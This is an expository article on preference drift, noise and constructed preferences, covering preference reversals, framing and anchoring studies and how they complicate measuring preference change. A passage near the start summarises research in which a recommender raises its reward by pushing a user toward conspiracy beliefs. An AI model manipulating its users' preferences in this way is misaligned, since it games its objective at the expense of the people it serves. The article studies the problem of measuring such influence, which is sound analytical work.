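# Constructed and Unstable Preferences as a Problem for Models of Preference Drift

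## What drift, noise and constructed preferences are

Preference drift is a change in a person's preferences that persists after the situation that produced it has ended. Psychologists, economists and pollsters can't observe drift directly, so they infer it from answers people give at different times, but those answers can also differ for other reasons. Suppose a woman rates a film 60 out of 100 in March and 75 in June. She may have come to like it more, in which case she would probably rate it near 75 again in September. Her liking may instead have stayed the same while her answers varied around it, so that she might have typed 70 on another evening in March and 62 on another evening in June. Or she may have had no figure in mind on either date and worked one out when asked, with the question appearing below a list of that year's prize-winners in March and after she had rated five bad comedies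 in June.

The scatter in her answers is noise, meaning variation that does not carry over from one occasion to the next. The influence of the prize-winners and the comedies is a context effect, a systematic change in answers caused by wording, response format, order or the other options on display. A figure she works out on the spot is a constructed preference, one that a person forms during elicitation from whatever considerations are salient at the time, rather than retrieving it from memory. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, whether as a choice, a price, a rating or a click. Construction and context effects often occur together but are distinct. Someone with a settled opinion of the film might still rate it higher after five bad comedies, because she uses the scale to compare films.

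The difference matters for AI because some researchers want to limit how far a system may shift its users' preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that the usual training methods assume preferences never change. They show that a system that maximises people's satisfaction at each moment can score higher by changing the people. In their toy example, a recommender turns a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first push loses 100 points by his original standards, and each later push gains 100 by his new ones. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose constraints on how much a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, but acknowledge that the system has to infer both from behaviour, feedback and language. Any such limit, including a penalty in a recommender's training objective,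 requires a numerical measure of the shift. If that measure is the raw change in the woman's ratings, the penalty also counts the noise in them, and a redesign of the rating screen could reduce it without reducing the system's influence on her preferences.

### A model of repeated answers

A small model keeps the explanations apart. Write y(t) for the answer on occasion t, and let

y(t) = u(t) + c(t) + e(t).

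Here u(t) is the latent preference, the unobserved quantity that the model assumes to lie behind the answers. The context effect is c(t). The noise e(t) has mean zero and variance s, and each occasion brings a fresh draw of it. The latent preference moves by

u(t) = u(t−1) + w(t),

where w(t) is a random step with mean zero and variance q, independent of the other steps and of the noise. Statisticians call such a path a random walk. If q is zero, the preference stays put for good.

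Now leave the context out (c = 0) and compare two answers that lie k occasions apart. The starting preference cancels, which leaves

y(t+k) − y(t) = w(t+1) + … + w(t+k) + e(t+k) − e(t).

Square this and average over many such pairs. Steps and errors are independent with mean zero, so every cross-product averages out and only the squares survive. The k steps contribute q each and the two errors contribute s each:

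expected squared difference = 2s + kq.

This is the lag test. Under pure noise the squared difference is 2s whether the second answer comes a week later or a year later. Under drift it climbs in a straight line with slope q. Take s = 1 and q = 0.1. At lag 1 the expected squared difference is 2.1, and at lag 10 it is 3.0. The arithmetic also runs the other way: somebody who found 2.1 and 3.0 in data would divide the rise of 0.9 by nine occasions, get q = 0.1, and recover s = 1 from what remains. (The steps here have no direction. A steady push of m points per occasion, which is what one might fear from a recommender, adds k²m² and bends the line upwards.)

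The woman's two ratings are not enough to separate noise from drift. If occasions fall a month apart, March and June are three steps apart and her squared difference is 225. Any s and q with 2s + 3q = 225 match it equally well, including s = 112.5 with no drift and q = 75 with no noise. The formula also describes an average, while 225 is a single draw from a wide distribution. Even with thousands of people, a before-and-after comparison at one lag cannot separate noise from drift, because it supplies one equation for two unknowns.

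### When the context moves

The lag test left out the effect of context. A context that stays the same doesn't change the result, because the constant c cancels when one answer is subtracted from the other. A context that changes at random each time, with variance v, adds 2v at every lag. This raises the whole line without changing its slope, so an analyst who forgot about context would attribute the increase to noise.

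Slow changes in context are harder to distinguish from drift. Suppose the film always appears on a screen with other films, and the selection shifts a little every month. If the context effect takes random steps with variance r, the expected squared difference at lag k becomes 2s + k(q + r), which depends on q and r only through their sum. With s = 1, r = 0.1 and a preference that never moves, it is 2.1 at lag 1 and 3.0 at lag 10, the same as when the preference drifts with q = 0.1 and the context effect is fixed.

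Real contexts may vary only within a range, as film listings do. In this version, the context effect on each occasion is 98 per cent of its previous value plus a small random change, and its long-run variance is 2.5. The noise variance is 1 in every column below.

| Lag | Noise only | Drift (q = 0.1) | Slow context, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
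| 50 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The last two columns separate eventually, but researchers who stop at lag 10 would have to distinguish 2.9 from 3.0. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a squared difference with mean 3 has a standard deviation of about 4.2, so they would need roughly ten thousand people, each contributing one pair, for that gap to reach two standard errors. Waiting longer helps less than one would expect from the table, because preferences may also move within a range. Someone whose taste for comedies rises and falls around a personal average would produce a curve that flattens in the same way.

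Memory can also tilt the line. If a person remembers last month's rating of a film and repeats it, the differences at short lags are too small. As her memory of the rating fades, the differences grow, even though her liking for the film has not changed.

A rising line is therefore evidence against pure noise, but not yet evidence of drift. To separate drift from the effects of context, the researcher has to hold the context fixed, assign it at random so that it cannot trend, or bring back an old one. For example, the researcher could show the June raters the March screen again. If their answers return to the March level, the screen caused the change.

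McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue that people in experiments often face unfamiliar or fictitious options and update their beliefs using cues from the context. A list of prize-winners may teach the woman that critics admire the film. If she keeps her higher opinion once the list is gone, a change that began as a context effect has become drift under the definition used here. Whether this happens in a given case is an empirical question. Simon et al. (2008) concluded from their experiments that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and that these preferences do not constrain later decisions. On that evidence, a constructed preference can fade without leaving a lasting change for a drift model to describe.

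### The weak and strong forms of the construction thesis

The model above assumes that a latent preference exists. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, begins with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, to illustrate three views of preferences. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. In the same way, preferences may exist as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, perhaps with bias. This is the view behind y = u + c + e. The second umpire calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, which corresponds to the view that elicitation commonly creates preferences.

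Tversky and Thaler argued that people construct preferences when asked for them, and Slovic agrees, but within limits that later summaries tend to drop. He claims that people often construct their preferences when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In these cases, he writes, people do not read their preferences off a "master list". One of his examples is contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay, in an imaginary market, to protect a wetland or clean the air. Few people have ever bought a wetland, so they probably don't have a price in mind before they are asked.

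Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in their collection *The Construction of Preference*, keep the same qualification when they ask whether people must "sometimes" construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, refer to "many expressions of preference". They compare measurement in such cases to architecture, which builds a set of values, whereas the older view compared it to archaeology. This is the weak form of the thesis, which holds that some answers, mostly to unfamiliar questions, have no stored preference behind them. A person can still have a long-standing preference for tea over coffee.

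The strong form is that no preferences are stored. The psychologist Nick Chater defends something close to it in *The Mind is Flat*. Collins, in *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, quotes him as holding that no one "has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires". Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), reviewing the same book, describe its thesis as the simple if stark claim that people find it hard to plumb their mental depths because there are none. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, make the weaker claim that consumers often lack well-defined preferences, although they also call consumer choice "inherently constructive", which sounds like the strong form. There are also positions between the strong and weak forms. Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, lay out a range of theories of choice. At one end, the brain computes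 a value for each option and favours the highest. At the other, it only compares the options with each other and may not compute values.

The experiments that Slovic reviews support the weak form well. They show that equivalent ways of asking produce different preference orders, often for options that were new to the participants. They don't establish the strong form, because failing to find a stored preference for a strange gamble is little evidence that people lack one for something familiar like tea.

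Repeated ratings probably can't establish or refute the strong form either. If someone stores no opinion of the film but builds one each time, in the same way and from the same cues, her answers will agree from month to month apart from noise. The lag test will then give a flat line at 2s, just as it would if she had stored a rating. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, argues more generally that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction. Stability under a constant procedure is therefore weak evidence for storage. Still, if she regularly rates the film higher than her neighbour does in front of the same screen, something in her has to persist. A defender of the strong form can reply that she retains memories of films and of earlier choices, and that these are not preferences. The disagreement is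 then partly about the word "preference", but it matters to a modeller, who has to decide whether u(t) stands for something in her head or only summarises how she tends to answer.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "constructed", which has two meanings. *Values and preferences* (2011), a review article, separates them. In the first sense, a preference is constructed if it changes across contexts. According to the review, all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context affects nearly every part of judgment. In the second sense, a preference is constructed if the person calculates it at the time of choice, which is a matter of degree and depends on goals, cognitive limits and experience. In the model, sensitivity to context is the size of c(t), and an experimenter can measure it by changing the screen. No variance in the equations corresponds to calculation, which concerns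 where the answer comes from.

### Three questions for every case

When answers change, it helps to ask what the researchers repeated, what varied between the occasions, and which explanations the data rule out. The woman rated the same film on the same scale both times, but three months passed and the screen around the question also changed, so her two answers don't rule out drift, noise or a constructed preference.

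Other designs are better at separating drift, noise and constructed preferences. When people in one sitting choose one of two gambles and then put a higher price on the other, the options stay the same while the response format changes, and a few minutes leave little time for drift. When pollsters ask the same people the same political question on three dates, the wording stays the same while time passes. Under certain assumptions, the third date lets them separate noise from lasting change, which two dates would not. The same questions apply to people whose judgments train AI systems, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) treats preference construction as a possible reason for their unstable answers, alongside moral change and noise. Ruling out noise in such data still doesn't show whether the person or the context changed, unless somebody recorded the context.

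## Gambles that people choose one way and price the other

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, describe a game that they ran on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino. One of its pairs of bets set an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24 against a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. The two have the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays:

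(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9.

Players first chose which of two bets, a safe bet and a long shot, they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. According to Slovic, players chose the two bets about equally often but put the higher price on the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent asked more for the long shot.

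This is a preference reversal, in which a person favours one option when asked one way and the other option when asked another way. It conflicts with procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should also want more money for giving it up than for giving up the other bet. A complete game took only one to four hours, so the likely explanations are noise and the method of asking.

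### From students to sceptical economists

The casino game repeated an earlier laboratory result. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had already noticed that the prices people set for gambles follow the amounts at stake, while their choices follow the probabilities. They built pairs of bets to exploit this difference, which let them predict the direction of the reversals.

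In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between bets in imaginary play, did about an hour of other work, and then named selling prices. Whenever they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of these students later asked more for the long shot. The opposite reversal was to choose the long shot and price the safe bet higher, and 144 of the students never made it. In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay to play each bet, which lowered prices and weakened the pattern. In the third, 14 students played for real money. They went through the choices three times and the prices three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before each final one.

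The table gives predicted reversals as a share of the times people chose the safe bet, and opposite reversals as a share of the times they chose the long shot.

| Study | Participants and method | Predicted | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first experiment | 173 students, imaginary stakes, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second experiment | 66 students, imaginary stakes, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
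| 1971, third experiment | 14 students, real stakes, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | 44 casino players, real stakes, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

Both real-money experiments used a procedure that rewards honest prices. After the player named a price, a roulette wheel generated a counter-offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the offer, and otherwise played it. Suppose a bet is worth 9 chips to a player. If she asks for 12 and the offer is 10, she has to play the bet when she could have had 10 chips. If she asks for less than 9, she may have to sell the bet for less than it is worth to her.

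She might still set her prices too high out of habit, or because she enjoys playing more than selling. To check this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included unfavourable bets in the casino, each the mirror image of a favourable one. The long shot above became a 10/12 chance of winning 5 chips and a 2/12 chance of losing 79. They predicted that the large loss would lower the price too much, whereas a player who wanted to keep her bets would have priced them higher. In 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the bet with the large loss, they put the better price on its partner. The analysis left out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers to unfavourable bets, mostly because players had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. The stakes were also modest, as players chose the value of their own chips and 32 of the 53 completed games used five-cent chips, although Slovic's later review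 gives the value as 25 cents.

Economists had reason to resist the result, because their theories assume that people rank their options and choose the one they rank highest. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) ran experiments they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts. Among other precautions, they paid people according to their answers, allowed them to declare indifference, controlled for the order of the tasks and tested for bargaining habits. They also had economists run the sessions, in case participants behaved oddly in front of psychologists. As Slovic reports, reversals remained common. The effect also persisted when other economists raised the payoffs or put the money on the desk in front of the participant.

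### Why the long shot gets the higher price

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that because someone pricing a bet has to answer in money, she may start with the amount she could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. She starts at 79 chips for the long shot, far above where she should end, and at 12 for the safe bet, which is close. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. In the first experiment, students priced the long shots an average of $3.56 above expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below it.

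The compatibility hypothesis generalises this idea. It holds that an attribute of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer, so money payoffs count for more when people set a price than when they choose. In one of several tests Slovic reviews, he and his colleagues replaced money prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Another test removed risk. People chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and also stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept for each. They chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time, but priced the later one higher 75 per cent of the time.

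A response format could also alter an answer without changing the weights. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared prices with ratings of attractiveness and argued that people combine the information differently in the two tasks. Under certain conditions, they could describe ratings as a sum of subjective probability and subjective value, and prices as a product of the same two quantities. On this account, a person attaches the same value to winning 79 chips in both tasks but uses a different rule to combine it with the odds. This is encouraging for modellers because the value is stable, but recovering it requires the right rule for each format.

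### Overpricing or circular choices

Reversals might also occur because a person's preferences run in a circle, so that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her prices could then accurately reflect her preferences, and the mistake would be to assume that preferences form an order.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the explanations by adding a fixed sum of cash to the comparison. Suppose a player chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. She is then offered a choice between each bet and 10 chips in cash. Her prices imply that she will take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet. If she does, her choices match her prices but are circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to the cash, and the cash to the safe bet. If she takes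 the cash both times, she has overpriced the long shot, since she priced it at 14 chips but would rather have 10. If she turns down the cash both times, she has underpriced the safe bet. If she takes the cash over the long shot but the safe bet over the cash, she has overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safe bet.

Slovic reports that only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular and that the other 90 per cent violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the patterns. "Overpricing" here means that the price is too high relative to the person's own choices, which may not be her true preferences. The classification also makes no allowance for error in the answers, so a careless choice between the cash and a bet would move a reversal from one category to another.

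### What errors alone would produce

Suppose that everyone does have a settled preference between the two bets but makes mistakes. Let p be the share of people who prefer the safe bet, r the chance of choosing the wrong one, and s the chance of putting the higher price on the wrong one. Someone who chooses the safe bet and prices the long shot higher has made exactly one mistake. Either she prefers the safe bet and erred in pricing, or she prefers the long shot and erred in choosing. So

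predicted reversals = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),
opposite reversals = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s,

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = (1 − 2p)(r − s).

If people err equally often when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. But with the favourable bets, the casino players made 185 predicted reversals and 25 opposite ones, an imbalance that equal error rates can't explain.

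Assuming more error in choosing than in pricing can come surprisingly close to the observed results. If players never made a mistake in pricing, they preferred the safe bet only in the 14 per cent of cases in which they priced it higher. To have chosen it in 47 per cent of cases, they must have chosen wrongly 46 per cent of the time. These figures predict 192 reversals and 32 opposite ones, not far from the 185 and 25 that occurred. It is also less striking that players who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 81 per cent of the time, since players who had chosen the long shot did so 90 per cent of the time.

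Lichtenstein and Slovic maintained that reasonable assumptions about error rates could not explain their results, and a 46 per cent error rate is indeed close to choosing at random. The students in the first experiment, however, reported fairly strong preferences. On a scale from 1 to 4, those who chose the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not. People can still be confident in a choice that they would not repeat.

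The second experiment gives better evidence that error alone does not explain the reversals. Across its 49 pairs, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the possible losses strongly affected choices. Students chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, and 34 per cent when the safe bet did. The losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two winning amounts was related to prices but not to choices. If choices and prices both came from one preference plus random error, anything that changed the preference should have moved both in the same direction.

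### How large a gap stable preferences allow

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works out the general consequences of unequal noise. It assumes that each person has one stable value for a lottery and uses it both to choose and to state a valuation. It then adds random error to that value and allows the error to be larger in one task than in the other.

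For example, suppose a lottery is worth $12 to someone, and she can have $10 for certain instead. Her stated valuations and the values behind her choices are both normally distributed around $12, but the standard deviation is $2 for the valuations and $8 for the choices. She will value the lottery below $10 in 16 per cent of cases but choose the $10 in 40 per cent, so she looks more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although her preference is the same in both tasks. If the certain sum is $14, the difference reverses, and 84 per cent of her valuations favour the cash but only 60 per cent of her choices do. In both cases, the extra noise in her choices moves the percentage closer to 50.

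If the noise only has to average zero, the theory allows any combination of choices and valuations. If the noise is also symmetric, a person's choice and valuation percentages must fall on the same side of 50. For the same to be true of the shares in a whole group, preferences must also be spread symmetrically around their mean and be independent of the noise. Without these two further assumptions, the group's shares may differ by up to 50 percentage points in either direction.

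The casino totals pass the strict version of the test, with players favouring the safe bet in 47 per cent of choices and 14 per cent of pricings. In the first student experiment the figures were 51 and 12 per cent, which fall on opposite sides of 50, though the first is only just above it.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied the test to 323 earlier experiments, most of them on preference reversals, and to 424 newer ones in which the same people gave both choices and valuations. In 72 per cent of the earlier experiments and 80 per cent of the newer ones, people showed the usual gap, favouring the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing. Yet under the strict assumptions, the test rejected stable preferences in only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the newer ones. With symmetric noise as the only assumption, the figures were 3 per cent and zero.

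Passing such a lenient test is weak support, so they also tested the choices against the average valuation in the newer data. If preferences are stable and the strict assumptions hold, most people should take the safer option when the amount on offer exceeds the group's mean valuation and decline it when the amount is lower. They estimated the mean from the stated valuations and sorted 68,448 choices into 40 bins by how far the amount on offer was from it. In 38 of the bins, most choices went the predicted way. People took the safer option 36 per cent of the time when the amount was below the mean and 65 per cent of the time when it was above.

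This may also explain why the gap is so often in the same direction. About 70 per cent of the choices involved an amount below the mean. In those choices, more noise leads people to choose the safer option more often, which looks like greater caution.

The agreement is weaker when the test uses each person's own valuation. Some people valued a lottery at about the amount on offer when that amount was below the group's mean. Part of their low valuation is probably error, so the lottery is likely worth somewhat more to them than they stated. Fewer than half of them should therefore take the safer option, but 55 per cent did. Only 22 of the 40 bins matched the prediction.

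A further analysis assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions. It rejected equal mean preferences in 77 or 82 per cent of 84 groups of experiments, depending on the method of estimation. But the differences had no overall direction. Choices showed more caution than valuations when people compared a certain sum with a two-outcome lottery, and less when the lottery had three outcomes. Pooling such cases can cancel opposite deviations, which is a reason to interpret the 38 bins cautiously. The rejections are also inconclusive, because the assumptions about noise could be wrong. The valuations were in fact skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean.

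Differences in noise can produce much of the gap between choices and prices, so the classic inference from that gap to the absence of a stable preference now looks too quick. Still, one stable value plus well-behaved noise does not fit many of the linked data sets, and the student experiments showed that losses and winnings affect choices and prices differently. The method of asking therefore probably changes the answer, but the reversal rate is a poor measure of how much. People's choices and valuations were still positively correlated, with estimates mostly between 0.31 and 0.42 before any correction for noise, so something about the person carries over from one task to the other.

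### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Plott later proposed, in his discovered preference hypothesis, that the inconsistency comes from inexperience. On this view, people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their answers reflect them. A casino visitor who has never sold a bet may price the first one poorly for lack of practice.

The main evidence comes from market experiments, in which Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1996) eliminated reversals with repetition, feedback and, in Slovic's words, "harsh penalties for being inconsistent". One such penalty is the money pump. If a player prefers the safe bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for 14, give her the safe bet in exchange for it, and buy the safe bet back for 8. She ends up with no bet and 6 fewer chips, and if her answers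 stay the same, the experimenter can start again.

Practice and penalties do not always stop reversals. The 14 students in the third experiment answered every question three times, for real money, and still reversed. Slovic also cites experiments in which reversals persisted even when participants could trade bets with one another or lost money to a money pump of this kind. The markets that did reduce reversals combined several pressures, so we can't tell which ones mattered.

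The successes are also hard to interpret. The player can escape the money pump by cutting her price for the long shot to 7, or by keeping her prices and choosing the long shot from now on. Either change makes her consistent, but the two leave her with opposite preferences between the bets. If the market reveals preferences people already had, people trained under different market rules should arrive at the same ranking. If the ranking depends on the rules, the market has taught them a preference. Reversals could disappear either way, and experiments on anchored prices suggest that people can be consistent around an arbitrary starting figure.

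If Plott is right, someone's early answers show a trend even when her preference doesn't change, because her errors shrink as she gains experience. If she instead learned the ranking from the market and keeps it after leaving, her preference has drifted. Her answers could look the same in both cases.

### When a platform changes the question

A film service might ask its users to rate titles for a year, then replace the ratings with choices between pairs of titles. If an analyst fits one latent preference to the whole log, any difference caused by the new method will appear in the model as a change in the users.

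The casino totals show how large such an error can be. If someone had logged the choices as one period and the prices as the next, the share favouring the safe bet would have fallen from 47 to 14 per cent within a few hours, which would have looked like a sudden taste for risk. Those figures do not carry over directly to films. Slovic recounts that in early work on gambles, ratings of attractiveness resembled choices more than they resembled prices, so a switch from ratings to choices might produce a smaller jump. But even if people weighed a film's qualities identically in both formats, a difference in noise would still move the shares. If ratings put a thriller above a comedy for 84 per cent of users, and noisier choices put it ahead for 60 per cent, the analyst would conclude that many users had lost interest in thrillers.

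The lag test from the previous section would not catch the mistake. In a two-year monthly log with the switch halfway, 1 in 23 of the pairs a month apart straddles the switch, against 6 in 18 of those six months apart, so the line rises with the lag as it would under drift. A penalty on shifting users' preferences would then penalize the recommender for a change the interface team made. The service could measure the jump by running both formats side by side for a while, assigning titles to them at random and collecting ratings and choices from the same users, but it has to do this before it retires the ratings.

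## Wording and arbitrary anchors

The wording of a question can also change while the response format stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes, one with a certain outcome and one with a gamble. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

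| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Loss (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The two certain options have the same outcome, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. The two gambles are also equivalent. Yet the wording changed the share of students who gambled by 50 percentage points, about ten times the standard error for groups of this size. Each student answered only one version, so drift can't explain the gap. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

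Tversky and Kahneman explain this reversal with prospect theory, their model of risky choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life counts for less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving a number of people is the square root of that number. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3 = 8.2, so the person chooses the certain option. If losses are the same but negative, 400 certain deaths count as −20.0 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so the person chooses the gamble. (The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and replaces probabilities with decision weights.) On this account, the wording changes the person's reference point but not her values.

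The result holds up in larger samples, though at about half the size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran the problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples, most of them at universities. They dropped the word "Asian" and named the country where each team worked. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations (99 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original. It was statistically significant in 31 of the samples, never significant in the opposite direction, and varied between sites no more than expected by chance. Their test statistic corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points, assuming two equal groups and a roughly even split between the options overall. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also records a 2021 experiment by Otterbring and colleagues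 that found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

### When the mix of wordings changes

Suppose a health app logs people's choices between a safe treatment and a risky one, but not the wording that they saw. In January 20 per cent of its questions use the loss wording, and by December 80 per cent do. With the original percentages, the share who gamble is

January: 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 78 = 38 per cent,
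December: 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 78 = 68 per cent.

The users seem to have become much bolder, although nobody's disposition has changed. The false trend equals the change in the mix multiplied by the gap between the wordings, here 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. With the 29-point gap from the replications, it would be about 17 points, still enough to mislead an analyst.

If the app had recorded the wording, the analyst could compare responses to the same wording and would find that 78 per cent of people gamble under the loss wording in both months. But this comparison works only if the choice of wording does not depend on the user. Suppose half the users are cautious, and gamble 8 per cent of the time under the gain wording and 58 per cent under the loss wording. The other half are bold, and gamble 48 and 98 per cent of the time, so the averages are still 28 and 78. In January the app picks the wording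 by coin toss. By December it has been optimised for uptake of the risky treatment, and it sends the loss wording to bold users and the gain wording to cautious ones. The share who gamble therefore rises from 78 to 98 per cent under the loss wording and falls from 28 to 8 per cent under the gain wording. To the analyst, one group would seem to have grown bolder and the other more timid, even though each user would still respond to either wording as they did in January.

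Both calculations also assume that only the current wording matters. Someone who has just read five questions about deaths may still be thinking about deaths when the sixth mentions survivors. *When good is stickier than bad* (Sparks and Ledgerwood, 2017) studies such sequences and how gain and loss frames differ within them. If one frame carries over more than the other, the analyst needs to know the order of the questions as well as their wording.

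### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

The psychologist David Mandel doubts that readers take the two versions of the disease problem to be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain option is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so someone who switches is being consistent. Mandel suggests that specifying exact numbers removes the effect or greatly weakens it. Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem to check this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and concluded that the effect is robust to precise wording. The "at least" reading is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

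A second objection applies even when the numbers are precise. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that logically equivalent wordings can leak information, because speakers do not pick their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago, so a listener can learn something about its history from the phrase. If a doctor describes a treatment by how many patients survive, a patient may take this as an implicit recommendation. If she then favours the treatment, she has responded to evidence, and she may have had a clear preference all along about what she wants from a treatment.

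Klein and colleagues also repeated an experiment that shows answers can shift in this way even when people have something definite to report. Participants were asked how much television they watch each day. On one version of the scale, the lowest answer was half an hour or less and the highest was more than two and a half hours. On the other, the lowest answer was up to two and a half hours and the highest began at four and a half. People given the lower scale were less likely to report more than two and a half hours, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that people infer from the scale how much viewing is normal and place themselves accordingly. They had all watched some actual amount of television before being asked, so the scale's effect doesn't show that they had nothing to report.

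Wording can also hide preferences. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73 per cent) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 per cent chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Added up, the first pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The second gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 students saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. The first group presumably also preferred more money to less but had not added up the options.

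The same paper includes a result that leaked information explains less easily. In a two-stage game, players had a 75 per cent chance of going home with nothing and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose before the first stage, and 26 per cent of 85 people chose the $45 prospect. Another 81 people were offered the same overall odds in a single stage, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, and 58 per cent of them chose the $45 prospect. One participant in ten played for real money, by drawing a ball from a bag. The proportions in the bag were known, so it is hard to see what advice the two-stage description could have contained.

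Some wording effects probably reflect what people infer from the wording, and others reflect how people break up a problem. Both can occur even when a person already has a preference. The effects of numbers that people know to be random are more informative about whether a preference existed, because people should not infer anything from such numbers about what an option is worth.

### Prices that start from a random number

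In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products, without telling them that the average retail price was about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar figure equal to the last two digits of their own social security number. This figure was the anchor, a number that people consider before giving their own answer. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. A random device decided whether one of these answers would lead to a real purchase.

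The next table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers with the fifth with the highest. The correlations are between each student's number and stated price, across all students.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
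| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

Within each group the prices make sense. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues use the term coherent arbitrariness to mean that the overall level of a person's prices is arbitrary but the differences between them are orderly.

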